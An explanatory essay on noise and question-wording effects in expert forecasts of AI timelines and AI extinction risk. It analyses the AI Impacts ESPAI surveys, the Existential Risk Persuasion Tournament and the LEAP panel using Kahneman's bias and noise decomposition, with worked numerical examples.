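# Noise in expert forecasts of AI timelines and AI risk

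## What level, pattern and occasion noise mean for a forecast

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern when machines will match human workers and how likely they are to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Researchers gather these forecasts by surveying AI scientists and by running tournaments for people with a good record of prediction. The answers vary widely, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. This 69-year gap is strange because an occupation seems to be a set of tasks.

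Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein offered terms for the different components of such variation in their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021). Most of their cases come from courts, hospitals and insurance offices, but they also cover forecasting. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book, describes software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days. The two estimates differed by 71% on average.

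### Bias and noise

Bias is the average error in a set of judgments, and noise is the variability of the errors. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony illustrates the difference with a kitchen renovation. Everyone in the household underestimates how long the work will take, and the average shortfall is the bias. Their estimates also differ, and that variability is the noise. Sibony adds that variability counts as noise only if it is unwanted. If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, but disagreement between two film critics isn't a problem.

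The two kinds of error combine in a simple way. Kahneman gave the formula to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, and called it trivial but extremely important:

Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose three forecasters put the arrival of some technology 1, 3 and 5 years too late. Their average error is 3 years, so bias² is 9. The errors lie 2, 0 and 2 years from that average, so noise² (the variance) is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. The mean squared error is (1 + 9 + 25)/3, or about 11.67, which equals bias² plus noise². Removing the noise would therefore reduce the mean squared error by about 2.67, however large the bias was.

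### Three sources of noise

The noise in that equation is what the book calls system noise, the variability among judgments of the same case. In *Using Algorithms in Governance*, Sunstein (2023) explains its sources with imaginary judges who hear benefit claims. Judge Smith is strict and Judge Jones is lenient, whatever the claim, which is level noise. Pattern noise arises because Judge Williams is reluctant to pay people with depression but readily pays people with chronic pain, while Judge Johnson does the reverse, though the two might grant the same number of claims overall. A judge's mood can also produce what the book calls occasion noise, by making the judge harsher on a tired day than on a good one.

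The three kinds of noise apply fairly directly to forecasts. With level noise, one forecaster gives high probabilities to every catastrophe on the list. With pattern noise, another is calm about most of them but alarmed about AI. With occasion noise, a third writes 8% on Wednesday but would have written 5% on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between.

The book's second equation, as Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set it out for cancer doctors, is:

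System noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise divides again, into a part that lasts and a part that passes. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, summarize the book's distinction as one between variability that observers see repeatedly and variability due to transient effects. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise* treats the two parts as independent, which is why they too add as squares:

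Pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Only occasion noise is inconsistency within one person. Someone with a strong stable pattern may give exactly the same answers every year and still contribute to pattern noise, because other people's answers rise and fall differently across the questions.

These equations have no separate term for the gap between 2047 and 2116. The gap appears to be a wording effect, which is a shift in a whole group's answers caused by how the question is phrased.

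### A worked example

Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction and the probability that nuclear war does. Forecaster A gives 10% to AI and 1% to nuclear war. Forecaster B gives 0.1% to both.

Raw percentages are a poor scale for such answers because they make the tenfold gap between 0.1% and 1% (0.9 percentage points) smaller than the gap between 10% and 11% (1 point). On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each tenfold step is one unit, so 10% is −1, 1% is −2 and 0.1% is −3. Kahneman and his co-authors also used relative differences in their audit of an insurance company. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the median difference between underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%, a figure that makes sense for small and large policies alike.

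| | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction | Forecaster's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Forecaster B | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Question's average | −2 | −2.5 | −2.25 |

Level noise is the spread of the forecasters' averages. A's average is 0.75 above the overall average of −2.25 and B's is 0.75 below it, so the level variance is 0.75², or 0.5625.

The AI answers average 0.25 above the overall average and the nuclear answers 0.25 below. This difference isn't noise, since extinction by AI may be more likely than extinction by nuclear war, but it has to be removed to find the stable pattern. If A and B differed only in level, A would have answered −1.25 on AI and −1.75 on nuclear war, and B would have answered −2.75 and −3.25. A's actual answers are 0.25 higher than this on AI and 0.25 lower on nuclear war, while B's are 0.25 lower on AI and 0.25 higher on nuclear war.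 The stable pattern variance is therefore 0.25², or 0.0625.

Suppose both people answer both questions on two occasions, and each answer is 0.2 above its value in the table on one occasion and 0.2 below it on the other. A's 10% then becomes about 16% on one occasion and about 6% on the other. The occasion variance is 0.2², or 0.04.

Pattern variance is then 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.1025, and total variance is 0.5625 + 0.1025 = 0.665. Averaging the variances of the answers to the two questions gives the same total. The four answers about AI (−0.8, −1.2, −2.8 and −3.2) have a variance of 1.04, and the four about nuclear war have a variance of 0.29. The square root of 0.665 is about 0.82, so a typical answer differs from the average for its question by a factor of six or seven.

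Level noise makes up about 85% of the variance here, but that share depends partly on the scale. In percentage points, leaving out day-to-day movement, the level variance is 7.29 and the stable pattern variance is 5.06. For the same four answers, level noise is therefore less than one and a half times the stable pattern noise in percentage points, but nine times on the log scale. Logarithms also don't suit every forecast. They put 90% and 99% close together, although the chance of avoiding the outcome is 10% in one case and 1% in the other, and an answer of exactly zero has no logarithm.

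### What a study needs

Suppose a researcher had asked A and B only about AI, and only once. The table's answers are −1 and −3, which have a variance of 1. The nuclear question alone would have given a variance of 0.25. The researcher couldn't tell whether A is gloomy about everything, is worried about AI in particular, or had read something frightening that day. Asking one question once gives the total spread for that question, but no way to divide it into level, pattern and occasion noise. The same is true of a survey that collects a single P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable, from each of a hundred experts.

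A study needs several forecasters to measure differences between them. Asking one person the same question twice can show only that person's occasion noise. Separating level noise from pattern noise requires the same forecasters to answer several questions. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes the data as a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each case. Level noise is the standard deviation of the row averages. Pattern noise can then be taken as what remains, but that remainder includes occasion noise, which is hard to separate.

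Some occasion noise is also counted as level noise. If A happened to be 0.2 high on both questions on the day of the survey and B 0.2 low on both, the level variance would be 0.9025 instead of 0.5625. Adding questions reduces this effect if the swings are independent from one question to the next. It does not help if a mood pushes all of someone's answers the same way, because on a single day that looks exactly like level noise.

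Isolating occasion noise requires asking the same person the same question more than once. The person should not recognize the question, or the second answer may be a memory of the first. Vasant Dhar, the reviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books, graded 120 student projects twice and relied on the large number to make him forget his earlier grades. An AI expert is unlikely to forget being asked about human extinction. Waiting longer reduces the effect of memory but allows time for news, so a changed answer may reflect proper updating rather than noise. This difficulty applies even to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey begun in 2025 that repeats some of its questions. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people many questions, so it is better suited to separating level noise from pattern noise.

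Real studies need far more than two people and two questions. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analyzed 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. Their simplest model attributed 26% of the variance to the experts' general severity and 18% to the papers, leaving more than half unexplained. They then let each expert weigh features of the papers differently, such as novelty or usefulness for teaching. Differences in weighting accounted for 49.5% of the variance, and severity's share fell to 11.5%. When they shuffled the features at random, the weighting share fell to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility did not explain the result. Much of the variance that had looked random was stable pattern noise, though part of it may reflect differences in labeling habits, because the experts assigned the feature labels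 themselves. Dropping experts and papers with only one rating reduced the severity estimate, which suggests that one answer is a poor guide to anyone's level.

### When disagreement is information

Calling all of this spread noise assumes that the forecasters should agree. That is reasonable for underwriters whose company treats them as interchangeable, but not for AI forecasters. Someone who trains large models and someone who studies arms control know different things, and their probabilities should reflect that. Kahneman told Nesterak that a team of people with diverse expertise should not produce identical judgments.

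Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a model that separates information from noise in forecasts. In their first example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters predict the chance of two heads. With no information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Over many rounds, these predictions have a variance of 0.0625 and the same covariance with the outcome, so all the variation is information. Another forecaster is given the result of an unrelated toss without being told that it is unrelated. This person also says 50% half the time and 0% half the time, so the predictions vary by the same amount, but all the variation is noise.

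A forecaster who hears the results of one relevant toss and one irrelevant toss, and treats both as relevant, will say 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The variance of the forecasts rises to 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, so the remaining 0.125 is noise. Bias is separate from noise. For example, a forecaster with no information who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will put the chance of two heads at 36% instead of 25%.

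The full model replaces coins with a hidden quantity, Z*, the sum of all the signals that bear on an event, which happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of it, Z. Then:

- Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*.
- Information is the covariance of Z with Z*.
- Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance.

These quantities are expressed on a transformed scale because probabilities cannot go below zero or above one. On the raw scale, a large bias leaves less room for noise, which makes the two hard to separate.

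Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with thousands of participants. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, and compared forecasters 30 days before each question resolved. Training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best performers together all improved accuracy, and the most consistent reason was less noise. This was true even of the training, which the organizers had designed to reduce bias. The best performers, known as superforecasters, had a noise estimate of 0.28 against 1.02 for untrained individuals, and an information estimate of 0.60 against 0.32. According to the model, removing all noise would cut the Brier score of ordinary forecasters by roughly half, removing bias would cut it by about a quarter,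 and perfect information would eliminate the rest. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a companion paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), found that averaging people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

That is a strong reason to take noise seriously in forecasting generally, but it is much less clear how far the proportions apply to AI. The tournament questions were open for at most 180 days and all of them resolved, with between 87 and 191 questions in each comparison. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term might include systematic effects that the model leaves out. They also combine the types of noise that the book separates, so their estimates do not show whether level, stable pattern or occasion noise made the forecasts less accurate.

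The noise in A and B's disagreement is therefore at most 0.665. Some of the level variance and stable pattern variance may come from one of them knowing things the other does not. The occasion variance of 0.04 is more clearly noise, because if nothing relevant changed between the two days, neither did anyone's information. If A and B had shared all their evidence and their AI forecasts still differed by a factor of a hundred, different information would be a poor explanation. They might still weigh the same evidence differently, and we would need outcomes to show whose weighting was better.

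### What the back of the target shows

In *Noise*, Kahneman and colleagues compare judgment to shooting at a target. Someone who sees only the back of the target, with no bull's-eye, can tell which team's shots are scattered but not which team's are off center. Scatter represents noise and being off center represents bias, so only noise can be measured without knowing the true answer. This makes the book's methods attractive for questions like human extinction, where no one can wait for the answer and then score the forecasts.

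The coin example qualifies this, because we can't tell the informed forecaster from the misinformed one without knowing the correct answer. Without it, we can measure only the spread of the judgments, which counts as noise only if we assume they should have agreed. For a single event, Satopää and colleagues call even separating noise from bias "difficult, arguably impossible".

Bias is still sometimes detectable. If "every task" and "every occupation" describe the same achievement, the average forecasts of 2047 and 2116 cannot both be right, so at least one of them is biased, though the forecasts alone do not show which.

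## How question wording moves AI forecasts

The dates 2047 and 2116 come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 15% responded. Many questions came in several versions, which were randomly assigned to respondents. The groups should therefore have held similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

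One random split was between the question about every task, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the question about every occupation, which it calls full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace and colleagues give these years for a 50% chance of each:

| Survey | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
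| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The 2016 figure for occupations may be two years too early, since *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) puts it 122 years after 2016, in 2138. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025) that results were coming soon, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026.

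### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts asked each question about timing in two formats. Half of the respondents answered fixed-years questions, which ask for the probability that AI reaches a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the last figure is 40 years because of a mistake in an early survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency. The other half answered fixed-probabilities questions, which ask how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person kept the same format throughout.

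A survey can ask for the probability that HLMI will arrive within a fixed number of years, or for the number of years until that probability reaches a fixed level. Both formats should produce the same forecast. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take to reach a 50% chance. In 2023, however, the 50% date for HLMI was 34 years ahead when the question fixed the years and 17 years ahead when it fixed the probability. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

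The raw answers already differ between the two question wordings. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The median answer to the fixed-years question was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. For the job of retail salesperson, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043, which was later than about 85% of forecasts from the fixed-probabilities group.

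It isn't clear why the two formats produce different forecasts. One possibility is that asking when something will be 90% likely presupposes that it eventually will be, while a doubter asked for its probability by each of three fixed years can answer 0% every time. It's also unclear which format is more accurate. In 2017 Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on this in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the two.

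### From three answers to a curve

Averaging them takes some work, because one group supplied years and the other supplied probabilities. AI Impacts first turns each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every future year. The curve comes from the gamma distribution, which starts at zero, climbs toward 100% and has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. If a person gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitted curve F is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

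(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The second step is to average everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, and it may not match anyone's own view. For example, if one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%.

In 2023, AI Impacts excluded 555 of about 17,800 answers from its analysis because they gave a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. It treated answers of "never" as 100 million years.

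A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three, and Adamczewski found that some of the curves fit badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. He tried flexible curves that pass through all three points, as well as a different measure of misfit. Neither changed the combined forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

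The averaging rule mattered more. When Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, the forecasts for HLMI, FAOL and four single occupations all began later and finished sooner. A minority with extreme answers can shift a mean a lot but has little effect on a median. Under the original method, the FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% only in 2843. The probabilities people gave to FAOL by 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%, so the mean falls in between, where few people's answers are. Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was the better choice, but his preferred analysis uses it and gives the task and occupation answers equal weight. That analysis gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

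The curves also extend beyond the answers respondents gave. The fixed-years questions about FAOL stopped at 50 years, or 2073, and the median probability for that date was 10%. About half of the data behind the 2116 figure therefore depends on how a gamma curve continues past 2073. Since the curve must eventually reach 100%, a respondent who wrote 0%, 2% and 10% is treated as certain that full automation will eventually happen.

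### Tasks and occupations

Curve fitting may exaggerate the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but it can't have created it. In the fixed-probabilities format, before any curve was fitted, the median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause of the gap, though they point to several differences between the questions.

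Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so respondents who expected a war or a collapse could reasonably have given later dates for FAOL. But under the original method, the probability of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the probability of HLMI has passed 50%. For disruption alone to explain this gap, it would have to prevent full automation in at least three of every five futures in which AI would otherwise have achieved it by 2051. AI Impacts didn't ask how likely a disruption was, but it is hard to believe that AI researchers thought it was that likely.

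The questions asked before the one on full automation of labor (FAOL) may also have affected the forecasts. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it. Someone who has just given a late date for one occupation can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. This may have improved the FAOL forecasts by making people think about hard cases, or it may have made them too late. Everyone who answered the FAOL question answered these questions first, so the survey can't separate their effect from that of the FAOL question itself.

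The best-supported explanation is that respondents understood "task" and "occupation" differently. A task might suggest something short and well specified, while an occupation includes judgment, responsibility and dealing with whatever comes up. In the 2023 results, the 50% dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the date for HLMI. These dates are inconsistent if surgery is a set of tasks and HLMI covers every task. Similarly, in the 2016 results, the date for AI researchers was at least 80 years away among respondents from each of Europe, North America and Asia, compared with 45 years for HLMI overall. Respondents gave these dates before they were asked to name a last occupation, so naming one can't fully explain the gap.

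If this is right, the forecasts of 2047 and 2116 are partly answers to different questions, and they contradict each other less than they seem to. AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending those rates of progress gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But this estimate is based on progress in individual research areas, and nobody knows how many of them would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

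Readers usually see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

### Three ways to ask about extinction

The wording of the risk questions varied less, and so did the answers. Respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the question included one of three descriptions of how this might happen. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports the medians and means, and Grace and colleagues report the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

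| Cause in the question | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The time limit lowered the mean, as it should. But asking about extinction from losing control of AI produced a higher median and mean than asking about extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a particular mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

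The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the effect look larger than it was. The share of people who answered 10% or more was 47% in one group and 51% in the other. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, passing half was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

All respondents also received a more general question, which asked them to assume HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, lower than the mean for any of the three extinction questions, even though the category seems at least as broad. Having to divide 100% among the outcomes may have lowered the highest answers.

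Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the main finding holds despite these wording effects. Across four questions and thousands of researchers, the median was never below 5%. It was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the result can't be due to enthusiasts for the topic. The argument is convincing for these four wordings, but they all asked for a percentage, so it may not hold for questions that ask for the answer in another form.

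### Percentages and odds

People who write 5% may not mean anything like 1 in 20. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), tested this by giving college graduates from the general public two versions of a question. In one, people answered with a percentage. In the other, they saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X".

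Yarrow Bouchard (2025) reports in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% in the first version of the question and 1 in 15 million in the second. Grace and colleagues say the test was about AI risk specifically, but also put the difference at nearly six orders of magnitude. Bouchard's figures differ by a factor of 750,000, compared with a factor of 100 between the AI forecasts of the imaginary forecasters A and B.

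Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this undermines ESPAI. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so rounding is unlikely to explain an answer of 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it is unlikely that all of them meant tiny numbers. If a few examples of rare events were enough to change people's minds, those who had thought about AI risk for longer should have come across such examples and lowered their estimates. Their median was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. She adds that the effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable.

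The strongest objection seems to be that the odds version could be as misleading as the percentage version, because a person who has just read about a 1-in-300,000 risk may start thinking in millions. The test also changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which change moved the answers. The argument about whole numbers is weaker, because the college graduates' median was also 5% when they answered in percentages. People who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could explain the 9%.

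Grace and colleagues suggest that technical training might make AI researchers less susceptible than the public. That is plausible, but AI Impacts did not ask researchers the odds version of the question. ESPAI is therefore fairly strong evidence that the typical researcher writes 5% or more when asked for a percentage, but not that the same researcher would accept a bet at 1 in 20.

### A forecast about other forecasters

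One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) caused problems in both how people read it and how the institute reported it. Panelists were given descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and had to estimate what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that date, choose each one as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

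The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained that the share of votes a panelist expects for an outcome can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. She should then expect "rapid" to get 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the votes. The expected share would be 23% if she expected the whole panel to choose correctly.

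The institute asked indirectly because people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. It accepted the criticism of its report, though, and by December 2, 2025 it had changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute told titotal that the point did not greatly affect the report's results, since several pieces of evidence supported each main finding.

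Correcting the report could not fix the answers of panelists who had misread the question. At least one, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had misread it, and others probably did too, since the scenarios ran to more than three pages. If some panelists gave a probability and others a share of votes, their answers would differ even if they agreed completely about AI. Readers of the results would mistake this noise for disagreement, even though everyone had been given the same wording.

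Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress, which might have raised everyone's expectations. This can't be checked because the question had only one version. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true, and said that LEAP would include tests of wording.

### When a wording effect becomes noise

Most of the ESPAI effects are differences between instruments. A format that made every HLMI forecast 17 years later would change the bias of the people who used it but not the variability among them, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavier than another adds the same two kilograms to everyone who steps on it. The shift would not be occasion noise either, because occasion noise arises within one person.

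The shift becomes noise when someone pools forecasts made under different wordings as if they answered one question, or compares people who answered different wordings. The size of this noise can be roughly estimated from Adamczewski's raw figures. In the fixed-probabilities format, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years, and for FAOL from 20 to 200 years. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve on a base-10 logarithmic scale, those ranges imply variances of about 0.17 and 0.23, or 0.20 on average. The medians of 20 and 70 years are 0.54 apart on the same scale. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of answer adds the square of half that distance, about 0.07, to the average variance. The wording would then account for roughly a quarter of the variance in the pool, and the rest would come from differences among people who had answered the same question.

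In Adamczewski's combined forecast, the middle half of the probabilities for full automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. He notes that part of this range reflects question wording rather than disagreement among experts. He still prefers to combine the answers, partly because Grace and colleagues had already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats.

An average shift can also hide large differences between people. Some researchers might give the same date in either format, while others might move by 40 years. ESPAI didn't measure these differences, because AI Impacts gave each person only one format to avoid confusing them. The closest comparison is between two risk questions that most respondents answered, one general and one about extinction, but these describe different outcomes, so a person could consistently give them different probabilities.

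## How far forecasters differ from one another

Forecasts about AI can differ by a factor of billions even when everyone answers the same question. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

### How the tournament worked

In a post for the institute, Williams counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear war, 9 on climate change and 15 on threats to humanity in general. The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common.

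Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). Everyone first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed and revised their forecasts in separate teams. Next, the institute merged the superforecaster teams with the expert teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone had to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI, nuclear war and other causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions.

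Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. The institute also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, because it could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which drew partly on the tournament's forecasts, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours each.

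### Eleven orders of magnitude

These were the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The disagreement within each group was much larger. Titotal put the institute's published individual answers on a base-10 logarithmic scale. For 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, leaving out answers of exactly zero. Titotal plotted those zeros at 1 in a quadrillion and excluded them from the standard deviations, but any such choice is arbitrary. The AI experts' answers were less scattered, ranging from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, apart from two outliers.

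A range of 11 orders of magnitude depends on only the highest and lowest answers in the group. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there is very little research on whether people can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion, so two forecasters who give those answers may not hold different views of AI. But Titotal also measured the range of the middle half of the answers, which excludes the extremes, and concluded that every group tended to vary by a factor of ten or more on every question.

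The answers for 2030 were more scattered than those for 2100. Among AI experts they covered about 10 orders of magnitude, and the middle half of the superforecasters' answers also covered a wider range. Titotal wasn't sure why. Part of the reason may be that most forecasters thought extinction by 2030 was nearly impossible and had little practice choosing between tiny probabilities. Morris, in another post for the institute, writes that people usually treat such probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked to think about them. If some forecasters treated the probability as zero and others exaggerated it, their answers would be far apart even if their beliefs about AI were similar.

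### Level and pattern in the tournament

The clearest sign of level differences is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), where people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Experts were also more pessimistic overall than superforecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, compared with 1% for superforecasters.

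Differences in level can't be the whole explanation, though. For natural causes such as asteroids, both groups gave about 0.004%. Karger had thought the experts might be more worried about everything, but he took this result as evidence against that. For nuclear extinction, the experts gave 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.07%, a ratio of about seven, close to the ratio for AI. The gap therefore depends on the risk, which suggests pattern differences as well.

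However, the 3% for AI comes from AI experts, while the 0.5% for nuclear war comes from a different group, nuclear experts. If specialists are especially pessimistic about their own subject, experts will look more pessimistic on both questions even if no individual is pessimistic about both.

The gap on AI extinction also changes with the date, from 200-fold to 8-fold. Applying the method used for forecasters A and B to the six medians in the table gives a level variance of 0.63 and a pattern variance of 0.08. Level makes up almost 90% of the difference between the two groups, even though the ratio shrinks by a factor of 25. But the split depends on the choice of questions as well as the choice of scale, and these questions are all about AI. A person who fears only AI would count as having a high level here, but mostly as having a strong pattern if the list also included asteroids and nuclear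 war.

Nobody appears to have published a full decomposition of the XPT answers, but the public data would allow one, using the same steps as for forecasters A and B. An analyst could take the first-stage estimates, which people made before seeing anyone else's, and keep only the people who answered every extinction question for 2100. The analyst would have to try several replacement values for the zeros, because choosing 1 in a million rather than 1 in a quadrillion could change the result a lot. Comparing the first stage with the last wouldn't separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise, because people had spent months arguing in between.

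### What months of debate changed

If forecasters disagree because they have different information, sharing it should bring them closer together. In the XPT it did so only slightly. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this much to persuasion, because news about AI safety during the tournament could have reassured the experts.

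The lack of movement would be surprising if participants had weighed the evidence like ideal reasoners. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for support for what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. The paper reports that strong believers in AI risk were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not their short-range ones. This gives the explanation some support, but people who sincerely think the danger is decades away would show the same pattern. The strong believers also overestimated how much long-range AI risk others would predict, which is harder to explain by a sincere belief that the danger is distant.

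Some participants blamed the format. Experts and superforecasters had been working for months before they met, and posting in the forum was optional. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive version in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, talked by video and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

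The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included an unrecoverable collapse of civilization as well as extinction, fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said the reason was the attention AI risk had received since the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. These numbers make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for the gap, but they don't show how much experts in general disagree, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly.

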